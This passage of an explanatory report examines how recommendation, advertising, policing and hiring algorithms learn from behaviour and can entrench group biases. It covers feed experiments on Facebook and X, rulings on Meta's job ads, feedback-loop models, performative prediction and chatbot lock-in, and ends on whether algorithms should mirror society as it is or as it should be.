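A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unrushed and 0.5 when rushed, neither of which was statistically significant. Yet the programs trained on their choices favoured own-group recommendations, by 1.9 places for the unrushed data and 3.3 for the rushed. The researchers explain that a program averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and reveals a faint tendency, and that sorting a list then magnifies it. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, people who inspect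 the training data for bias could miss it. But haste didn't make these men more biased, so the experiment doesn't support the first step of the argument.

The team also studied Facebook's News Feed. Over Zoom, interviewers watched 662 US users open their feeds, noted the apparent race of the people who had written the first 60 posts, and had the users rate how much they wanted to see each one. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed put those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher. This is a small shift in a list of 60, but the feed's ranking matched users' ratings so loosely that the shift put own-group posts from the least wanted quarter about level with posts from other groups in the next quarter. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the shift was 1.11 places.

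They found no such gap in People You May Know, the Facebook program that suggests new friends. The theory predicts this, because users report that they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the comparison is imperfect, because the interviewers asked how familiar a suggested friend was, not how much the user wanted to add them. The two programs must also differ in many ways besides the speed of the behaviour they learn from.

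The researchers could compare wishes with behaviour for 104 of the US users. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because the feed shows fewer posts by other groups and users then neglect some of those. Some of that neglect may not come from prejudice, since people often like a close friend's post out of courtesy. But a feed that learns from those likes would still count them as a preference for seeing more of the same people.

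Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small sample of users to find out which kinds of post people click on more than they say they want, then correcting the rankings for the difference. Whether this would help depends on how people answer the survey.

### When a feed follows what users say

Milli and colleagues studied this question with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement feed would have shown each person. For a chronological feed, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

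Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75, which is large. The engagement feed's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 standard deviations each), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17).

Participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. The company was not far off in taking this behaviour as a sign of what users wanted from tweets in general, but for political tweets, the behaviour conflicted with what users said they wanted.

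The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets the person had judged. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

The drawback was that nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The tweets users asked to see were less hostile towards their own side, but about as hostile as before towards the other side.

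This is the reverse of what Agan and colleagues found for race and religion, where stated preferences were more even-handed than the feed. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, asking people what they want removes only the biases they would rather not have, and a feed built on their stated preferences would still reflect the prejudices they are comfortable with. In a further test, the researchers avoided the problem by breaking ties against hostile tweets, but they had chosen that aim themselves.

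A real platform might do better than this experiment. It could pick from millions of posts, so it would be more likely to find civil ones from the other side. The experiment had only 20 to pick from, and Twitter had already selected half of those for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged every tweet one by one, which people don't normally do when scrolling.

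### Switching the algorithm on and off

A feed that is angrier on a given day may not change anyone's opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

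Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for this null result. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X, as Twitter was now called, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. For people used to the algorithm, switching it off changed none of the political attitudes they measured, just as in the Meta study. But for people used to the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved their opinions in a conservative direction:

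| Outcome | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Holds an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follows conservative accounts on X | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The last row may explain why the effect runs only one way. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users responded by following conservative activists, whose accounts stay in those users' chronological feeds after the algorithm is turned off. A chronological feed can therefore reflect the algorithm's past influence as well as the user's own wishes, which complicates its use as a baseline in the study by Milli and colleagues.

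The effects are modest, about 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the political questions. They come from the quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed, and these people may be unusual because the algorithmic feed is the default. More conservative opinions also don't amount to support for the status quo. For example, someone who rejects the criminal investigations into a former president is challenging existing institutions.

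Neither switch in the experiment significantly affected which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives. People who switched to the algorithm used X more than those who didn't, but they didn't report being happier or unhappier. This doesn't support the companies' assumption that more use means more satisfaction, nor does it confirm the pessimistic rows of the two-selves model, although a question about life as a whole is an imprecise way to measure the effect of one feed.

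### Which behaviour counts?

So far this report has used "behaviour" for many different acts, and a company has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) shows why that decision matters. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, such as tradition, security and caring. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed, and the researchers checked which of these posts the algorithm promoted.

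People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (the average correlation was 0.30). But among the posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote those that fitted the user's values less well (−0.15). This second correlation was clearly negative for Democrats (−0.23) but close to zero for Republicans (−0.04), and slightly positive for Republicans in a repeat of the study.

The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about conformity, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring for other people and for nature. Of all the results from feed experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that ranking by engagement favours the existing order. But the algorithm also boosted posts that express openness to change, though by less, and someone who posts about security may well be demanding that a government do something new.

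Replies may explain this. The posts that users liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and for Democrats slightly contradicted their values, presumably because people often reply to object. According to code Twitter published in 2023, the feed could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argued with a post would then get more posts like it. If Twitter had weighted likes more heavily than replies, it would still have been following revealed preferences, but quite different ones.

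The evidence for this last step is thin. It rests on 961 acts by 149 people, about 65 of them (6.8%) replies, and Epstein and colleagues say an experiment still needs to test it. An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), points in a somewhat different direction. It found that the feed gave far-left users about 22% more exposure to far-left accounts they followed, though with only 51 such users the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Both findings may be right, because a post can come from a political ally and still express values the reader doesn't share.

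### How a job ad for everyone can reach only men

In advertising, people's behaviour determines who sees a job ad. When somebody opens Facebook, advertisers bid for space on the screen. In a simple auction, the platform multiplies what each advertiser will pay for a click by the probability that this person will click, which gives the income it can expect from showing the ad once.

Suppose an employer who wants to reach everyone bids $2 a click for a job ad, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad is worth 4 cents to the platform when a man sees it and 2 cents when a woman does. If a rival ad is worth 3 cents per view for either, the platform will show the job ad to every man and the rival ad to every woman, so women, who were predicted to be half as likely as men to click on the job ad, never get the chance.

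Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 20 men and 10 women would have clicked. A third of the interested people are women, and none of those women hears about the job. This would be a problem even if clicks perfectly showed what people want, since those ten women miss out because of what other women tend to do. The employer could win the women's views by bidding more than $3, but would then pay more for everyone.

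Real auctions rarely produce such a clean split, because the rival ads differ from one moment to the next. If their values were spread evenly between 0 and 6 cents, the job ad would win two-thirds of the auctions for men and one-third of those for women, so the gap in its audience would match the gap in click rates. If most rivals were worth about 3 cents, the auction would widen the gap, and if all of them were, only men would see the job ad.

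An ad can reach fewer women than men even if women click just as often. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that they intended to reach both sexes equally. Fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers prize young women as an audience (aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute) and bid more to reach them. An algorithm that buys the cheapest views will therefore show the ad to more men.

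The table sets this explanation beside the earlier example, with the values in cents per view.

| What differs | Viewer | Job ad | Rival ad | Platform shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rates | Man | 4 | 3 | Job ad |
| Click rates | Woman | 2 | 3 | Rival ad |
| Prices | Man | 4 | 3 | Job ad |
| Prices | Woman | 4 | 5 | Rival ad |

Prices can keep women from seeing the job ad even if nobody is prejudiced about women and science and the click records contain no such prejudice. Women miss the ad because reaching them costs more, perhaps because shops value them highly as customers. Critics who trace every skewed outcome to biased data would miss this cause.

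Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that Facebook delivered ads to a skewed audience even when the advertiser had chosen a highly inclusive one. The skew came partly from the market for views and partly from Facebook's predictions about which ads were relevant to whom. An ad's content and budget each made a significant difference. Budget matters because a small one may run out before it buys any of the more expensive views.

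### Rulings on Meta's job ads

In the best-known recent tests, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job vacancies and let the platform's system choose the audience. Global Witness told British regulators that, in one set of tests, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists. The vacancies came from the job site Indeed, and their pictures and wording favoured neither sex, according to Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

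Price alone can't explain these results. If women's views cost more, every job ad should lean towards men, but the ads for nursery nurses and psychologists went mostly to women. Facebook's system must have predicted that women and men would respond to different jobs. The tests don't show whether it exaggerated the difference. Most mechanics are men and most nursery workers are women, so the audiences may have been about as lopsided as the occupations.

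Under the law on indirect discrimination, a practice that looks neutral is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification, even if it doesn't exaggerate existing differences. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated in this way, after a complaint by Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in tests in several countries in 2022 and 2023, about 91% of the views of ads for typically male jobs went to men, and about 79% of those for typically female jobs went to women. Meta acknowledged that data on gender could play a part in its algorithm, but failed to rebut the presumption that it had discriminated.

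The institute did not need to find that anyone at Meta had intended this. It held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, Dotto (2025) reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute based its decision on Dutch equal treatment law, which draws on European Union law.

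Meta usually responds that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. That is true, and the ban prevents employers from deliberately excluding women. But the skew in these tests arose after the advertiser had asked to show the ad to everyone. The ban also means that an employer who notices too few women are seeing an ad can't buy extra views from women to make up for it, so only Meta can correct the delivery.

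On 10 October 2025, France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found, as the Dutch institute had, that Meta's system treated users differently according to sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make sure their job ads did not discriminate and gave them three months to respond, but Meta rejected the decision that November and said it was assessing its options, Reuters reported. A recommendation from the watchdog is much weaker than a court order.

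American complainants have challenged Meta's ad delivery in court and before a regulator. Meta had already settled a Justice Department case about housing ads by agreeing to build a new system to correct their delivery. Real Women in Trucking has filed a charge with the federal employment regulator, alleging that Meta steers job ads away from women and older people. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued over education ads, which it says Meta divides by race. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) reports that a court in Washington, D.C., described that practice as "archetypal" discrimination. Brody calls the suit the first legal challenge to racial segregation in Meta's education ads, and sees state consumer protection law as a way forward while the federal government retreats from enforcing civil rights.

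## Can the loop between users and algorithms hold society in place?

If Meta shows a job ad for mechanics almost entirely to men, almost all the clicks on it will come from men. If the company then trains its system on those clicks, the system will have hardly any evidence about women who would have wanted the job. The next version will probably show such ads to men again, and its predictions will look accurate.

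An algorithm's output affects what people see and therefore what they do, and records of what they do become training data for the next version. This feedback loop can entrench, widen or close a gap between groups, depending largely on how the algorithm distributes attention and what its makers measure.

### Two sources of equal quality

Suppose two news sites are equally good, so that 10% of people who see a link to either site click on it. By chance, site A has 6 clicks so far and site B has 4.

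A feed might show each site in proportion to its share of past clicks. If site A has 6 of the first 10 clicks, it gets 60% of the views and, on average, 60% of the new clicks. A's share becomes 7/11 if the next click goes to A and 6/11 if it goes to B. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. A's average share stays at 60% after every later click too, so on average its early lead never shrinks, although nothing about the site justifies it.

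Luck still puts B ahead about a quarter of the time, but it matters less when the sites start with a longer history. If they start with 600 and 400 clicks, A's share will nearly always settle between 57% and 63%.

If the feed shows only the leader, readers no longer see B. After 1,000 more clicks, A has 1,006 and B still has 4. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that readers overwhelmingly prefer A.

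Now suppose the feed shows the leader, A, in nine views out of ten and picks between A and B at random for the tenth. After 10,000 views, A has had about 9,500 views and 950 new clicks, and B about 500 views and 50 new clicks. Judged by clicks alone, A still looks 19 times as popular. But if the company divides clicks by views, it gets 10% for both sites and sees that they are equal. The company needs both changes, because without the random views it would have no new evidence about B, and without the division it would mistake exposure for quality.

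### Sending police where the records point

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a similar process using an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in one area and a black ball for each crime on record in another. Every morning the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the area it represents and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

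When the areas have equal crime rates, the process works as it did in the example of the two news sites. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, the long-run share of patrols in the red area is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6. The police never learn that the crime rates are equal, no matter how many years of data they collect.

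Suppose crime differs slightly between the two areas, so that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one and 11% of visits to the other. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give the second area 52.4% of them, but in the long run the urn model gives it all of them. The second area gets more visits and yields more crimes per visit, so its share of new records is always larger than its share of old ones.

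However, reaching this long-run outcome can take a very long time. If each area starts with ten recorded crimes and we ignore chance, the second area's share of patrols reaches 60% after about 1,400 recorded crimes and 75% after more than two million. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated the urn over 1,000 days using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Patrols moved towards going only to the area with the most crime, which should have received 57% or 61% of them, depending on the comparison area. The results were similar when no balls disappeared.

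The runaway result also assumes that the records contain only crimes found by officers, but residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives the second area 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error completely, but here they remove most of it. The danger is probably greatest for offences such as drug use, which rarely have a victim to call the police.

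Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes officers find. If the police visit one area on 90% of days and the other on 10%, they ignore 90% of the crimes they find in the first area and 10% of those they find in the second. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the right proportions. The remedy works only if officers find crime at the rate at which it happens. If they search more people per visit in one area, the records will exaggerate crime there even after the correction.

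### Predictions that help to come true

In the urn, predictions change the records but not the amount of crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcome itself. In one of its examples, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to the actual risk. A bank that predicts 10% will see 15% default. It retrains its model, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. Both figures keep rising toward 20%, where they match. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes at that point would find no error, although the bank's pricing causes half the defaults.

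Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model again. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. Without those conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model.

This loop doesn't preserve every prejudice. If the bank starts out believing that 40% of the group will default, it sees 30%, then 25%, and ends at 20% as before. The bank corrects its belief because it lends to everyone and sees how many people default. If it refused anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, it would never lend to this group or discover its mistake.

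A stable model may not have the smallest error, either. In a numerical version of another of their examples, an outcome would happen to 60% of one group and 40% of another if predictions had no effect. For each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the group's actual rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts 63.3% and 36.7%, which match the resulting rates. A model that predicts 70% and 30% gets the rates wrong, because they become 65% and 35%. But its average squared error is smaller, because it pushes the groups further apart and so makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

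Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, no matter how they influence what happens, but are often undesirable. A company therefore can't defend an algorithm just by pointing out that its predictions came true.

Some predictions make the outcome they predict less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, since drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another one. Crime forecasts might have a similar effect when they direct police patrols, because patrols can deter crime. Crime in an area could even fall while the number of crimes police record rises.

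### Small biases that grow in training

A bias can also grow during a single round of training, before any user responds. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a program to recognise what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures it learned from, but in only 16% of its predictions for new ones. Across all activities, the gender bias grew by 5 percentage points on average, although it grew for slightly fewer than half of them.

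The researchers then required the program to keep the proportion of men in each activity close to the proportion in the training pictures. This reduced the average amplification for activities by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. The programs they tested are long out of date, but the likely cause of the amplification is still relevant. When a picture is unclear and the program has to give one answer, it will be right most often by choosing the more common one.

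In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this explanation and also tested whether the bias passed back to people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but the participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

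When the researchers instead trained the program on accurate labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it reproduced that lean, but when the labels were random with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. It could learn nothing from the faces, so its best strategy was to always give the more common label, which would be right 53% of the time. Programs are therefore most likely to exaggerate a bias when people's judgements are inconsistent, as they often are about job applicants.

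A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased program. For each face, they gave their own answer, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the program, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, "sad" rose to an average of 56.3% of their first answers, and to 61.4% in the last part of the experiment. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for the same face, so they had learned its bias.

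The researchers found no such drift when people saw answers from other people. Participants changed their minds in 33% of their disagreements with the program but only 11% of those with another person. Part of the difference came from the label "AI". When the researchers presented the program as a human, participants changed their minds 17% of the time.

The experiment didn't complete the loop, because nobody retrained the program on data from the people it had influenced. It also didn't test whether the bias lasted. A loop can also spread good judgement. In another task, where participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

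### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make the most ambitious argument that chatbots could hold beliefs in place. In their account, chatbots learn what people believe and repeat it to them. This agreement makes people more confident, and later models learn from these more confident people. The researchers predict that the population will eventually settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift.

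Their mathematical model has *N* agents, one AI and *N* − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each agent repeatedly measures it, with random errors. The users don't talk to each other. They tell the AI what they believe and how certain they are, and the AI combines their beliefs and broadcasts the result. The AI multiplies each user's stated certainty by a weight λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own evidence, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth of its stated certainty.

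Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. Suppose each user gains one unit of certainty. The AI adds these up and gains (*N* − 1)λ₁ units. Each user then gains λ₂ times that amount, or (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, even though no one has learned anything new.

This echo fades if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and grows with each round if it is above 1. New measurements add certainty only at a steady rate, so a growing echo eventually outweighs them, and the early measurements determine the final estimate. Qiu and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the truth when the product is at most 1, and that the probability of this is zero when the product is greater than 1.

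With *N* = 101 there are 100 users, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so any weights above 0.1 cause lock-in, even though everyone heavily discounts what they hear. With weights of 0.2, the echo quadruples on each trip.

The theorem shows that the final estimate will not be exactly right, but the estimate could still be close. If the 100 users' early errors are independent, they will mostly cancel out, and the group may lock in a good estimate. A large error is more likely if the users start with the same mistake, as people who grew up with the same prejudice might.

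The low threshold also depends on the AI adding up everyone's certainty. If it took an average instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that people give each person less weight in a larger group, noting that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people.

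Engineers may be able to reduce the double counting by training models to discount reports that merely repeat earlier ones. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulated loop in which people with no new evidence kept repeating an AI's own conclusions back to it. This training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

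### A hundred simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions, taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their opinions, and revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it.

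The agents' opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, even on a topic where they had begun evenly divided. But the agents received no new evidence, were told to consult the authority and were copies of a single model. Real users argue with chatbots and with each other. A loop can also make everyone agree without preserving what most people believed at the start. Some agents switched from worrying about population decline to welcoming it, which is an unconventional view.

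### What happened in real conversations

For evidence about real people, the team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under more general ones. They measured diversity by comparing random pairs of concepts. The diversity score is near 1 if the smallest branch containing both concepts usually contains most of the tree, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

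The diversity of these concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-3.5-turbo, diversity rose significantly on three of the researchers' six measures and fell significantly on two. The researchers suggest that people may have learned to use the chatbots for more purposes, or moved some specialised work from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-turbo, though they don't think the second explanation accounts for the difference in moral and political concepts.

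The researchers then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If models were learning people's ideas and feeding them back, diversity should start to fall faster after each switch. On the main measure it did after all three switches, although one switch gave mixed results on the other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

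These results are suggestive at best. The study covers only three switches, and a new version can change how people use a chatbot for reasons unrelated to what it learned from them. For example, better coding skills could attract programmers. The researchers also measured what people talked about, and two users who mention abortion may hold opposite views on it. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments.

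### Newer evidence on people, machines and the web

Experiments have not settled whether groups that mix people and AI agents lose diversity. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a network of people ended with the most varied opinions, while a mixed network seemed to converge faster. But the researchers ran each of these conditions only once, so chance could explain the difference. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories. Groups of only AI agents lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

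*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports simulations of the loop between users and recommenders, based on real data from online shopping and music streaming. As the loop continued, each person's choices became less varied under every recommender the researchers tried. However, the researchers didn't observe the loop in real use, and a narrower taste in music doesn't by itself keep one social group ahead of another.

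The web now meets one condition for a loop between language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages and estimated that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages that automated crawlers could reach in August 2026. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Because companies train language models largely on pages that crawlers can reach, older models increasingly influence the style and norms of newer ones.

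The overall figure may overstate the influence. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the sites that other important sites link to most, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. A company that gave more weight to central sites would take in less AI text.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 35% of new websites were wholly or partly AI-written by mid-2025. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the researchers tested six common fears about AI text using monthly samples of English-language sites, and the data supported two. More AI text was associated with a narrower range of meanings and a more cheerful tone. The researchers found no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style. Later models trained on a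 narrower web could become narrower too, but the study didn't test this.

### Trying what the records don't favour

The random views in the news sites example are a simple form of exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a more selective form on job applications to a large American company. They compared the company's recruiters with two programs that chose whom to interview. One picked the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired. The other gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were harder to predict because the data included few people like them.

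Suppose one applicant has a predicted 30% chance of being hired and a bonus of 4 points, and a second has a 25% chance and a bonus of 16 points. The standard program ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring program ranks the second higher, by 41 points to 34. If the company interviews more people like the second applicant, the uncertainty about them shrinks, and so does their bonus. These applicants will then keep getting interviews only if enough of them turn out to be good.

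| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard program chose few Black and Hispanic applicants even though it retrained on new data after every 100 applicants. It learned only about the kinds of applicant it had already selected. The exploring program chose far more Black and Hispanic applicants, and their share showed no downward trend over the 16 months of data. The company was much more likely to hire applicants chosen by either program than those chosen by its recruiters.

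Exploration isn't neutral either. The exploring program chose more applicants with unusual records. Only about 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic, so it selected them for interviews at nearly twice the rate their numbers would predict. It chose fewer Asian applicants, who were the largest group and so had more common records. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the program, the Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell to 14%, close to their share of applicants.

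The study was also retrospective, so if the exploring program selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had seen only five, it could learn from only those five. Hiring also depends on the company's own interviewers, who may be prejudiced. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of employees, too few to show whether the programs had found better workers.

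Exploration can also mean giving people different answers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates 60 people judging in turn whether a piece of information is true. When they all saw the same prediction from an AI that was right 85% of the time, the group reached the right conclusion 85% of the time. When each person saw an independent, equally accurate prediction, the figure rose to 99%, because one error could no longer mislead everybody. The gain would probably be smaller with real chatbots, because they learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. Variety may also protect diversity in creative work, since *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that using more varied AI agents helped to preserve the range of stories and ideas that people produced with them.

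People's attitudes can change for reasons outside the loop, but an algorithm that relies on many years of records may be slow to reflect the change. Suppose women's share of the people interested in a job rises suddenly from 10% to 30%. A year later, a program that gives equal weight to ten years of unbiased records will put the share at 12%, while one that uses only the last two years will put it at 20%. But dropping old records doesn't stop a program's results from becoming more and more skewed when it learns from data it has shaped. In the Oakland simulation, this happened in the urn model even though old balls were continually removed. A company that wants to keep up with its users therefore needs recent records that include people its algorithm would not have chosen.

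## Should an algorithm match society as it is or as it should be?

Even if a company had good enough records to measure society accurately, it would still have to decide whether its algorithm should match what it measured. People who want accurate algorithms and people who want algorithms to reduce inequality often disagree about this, and so do European and American lawmakers.

### Three targets for pictures of engineers

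Suppose women are 15% of a country's engineers, 25% of the people in web pictures labelled "engineer" and 50% of adults. The web share could well be higher than the workforce share, because companies like to show mixed teams in their brochures. A search engine could aim to match any of these three figures in its image results for "engineer".

| Share of women in the results | Whom it helps | Whom it could mislead |
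|---|---|---|
| 25%, as on the web | A researcher studying how websites portray engineers | Anyone who assumes the pictures show who really does the job |
| 15%, as in the workforce | A student who wants to know who her colleagues would be | A child who concludes that women can't be engineers |
| 50%, as in the population | A teacher making a poster to show that anyone can become an engineer | A student who expects half her colleagues to be women, or a politician who sees no gap to close |

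Each figure also depends on choices about what to count. Women might be 15% of all engineers but 25% of those who started work last year. In a count of web pictures, a photograph that appears on 1,000 pages could count once or 1,000 times.

The best target depends on what users will take the output to mean. Someone who needs a picture for a brochure isn't looking for a statistic, so a page of results with equal numbers of women and men is unlikely to deceive them. But if someone asks a chatbot what share of the country's engineers are women, the right answer is 15%, and "about half" would be false even if the company meant well.

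People who search only for a picture of a job still pick up an impression of the job. In experiments by Vlasceanu and Amodio, balanced pictures made participants more willing to hire a woman for an unfamiliar job. A balanced results page for "engineer" might give users a less accurate idea of who does the job but make them fairer when they hire for it. The search engine could show the actual share of women in the job beside the pictures, although many users wouldn't read it.

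Compromise is harder when an algorithm decides who gets a loan or a college place, because the choice between matching society as it is and as it should be then determines who is turned down.

### Are the data accurate, or are the groups equal?

A college may want to admit applicants with potential, intelligence and diligence, but it can't observe these traits directly, so it has to rely on measurements such as test scores and school grades. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that much of the disagreement about fair algorithms comes from confusing the traits with the measurements.

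Friedler and her colleagues call a procedure fair if people with similar traits get similar decisions. More exactly, if two applicants differ by no more than a small amount ε in the traits that matter, their outcomes must differ by no more than another small amount ε′. The college can't check this because it doesn't know anyone's true traits. It has to assume something about how those traits relate to the measurements, and the researchers describe two such assumptions.

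One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that any two applicants' measurements differ by almost the same amount as their true traits. The other, "we're all equal", is that true traits have almost the same distribution in every group. The researchers compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the members of one group would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution.

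Suppose applicants from group A score 70 on average and those from group B score 60, with the same spread. If the test measures ability accurately, the college should use the same cut-off for everyone, say 65. If the groups are equally able, the test understates group B's ability by 10 points, and a cut-off of 65 for group A corresponds to 55 for group B.

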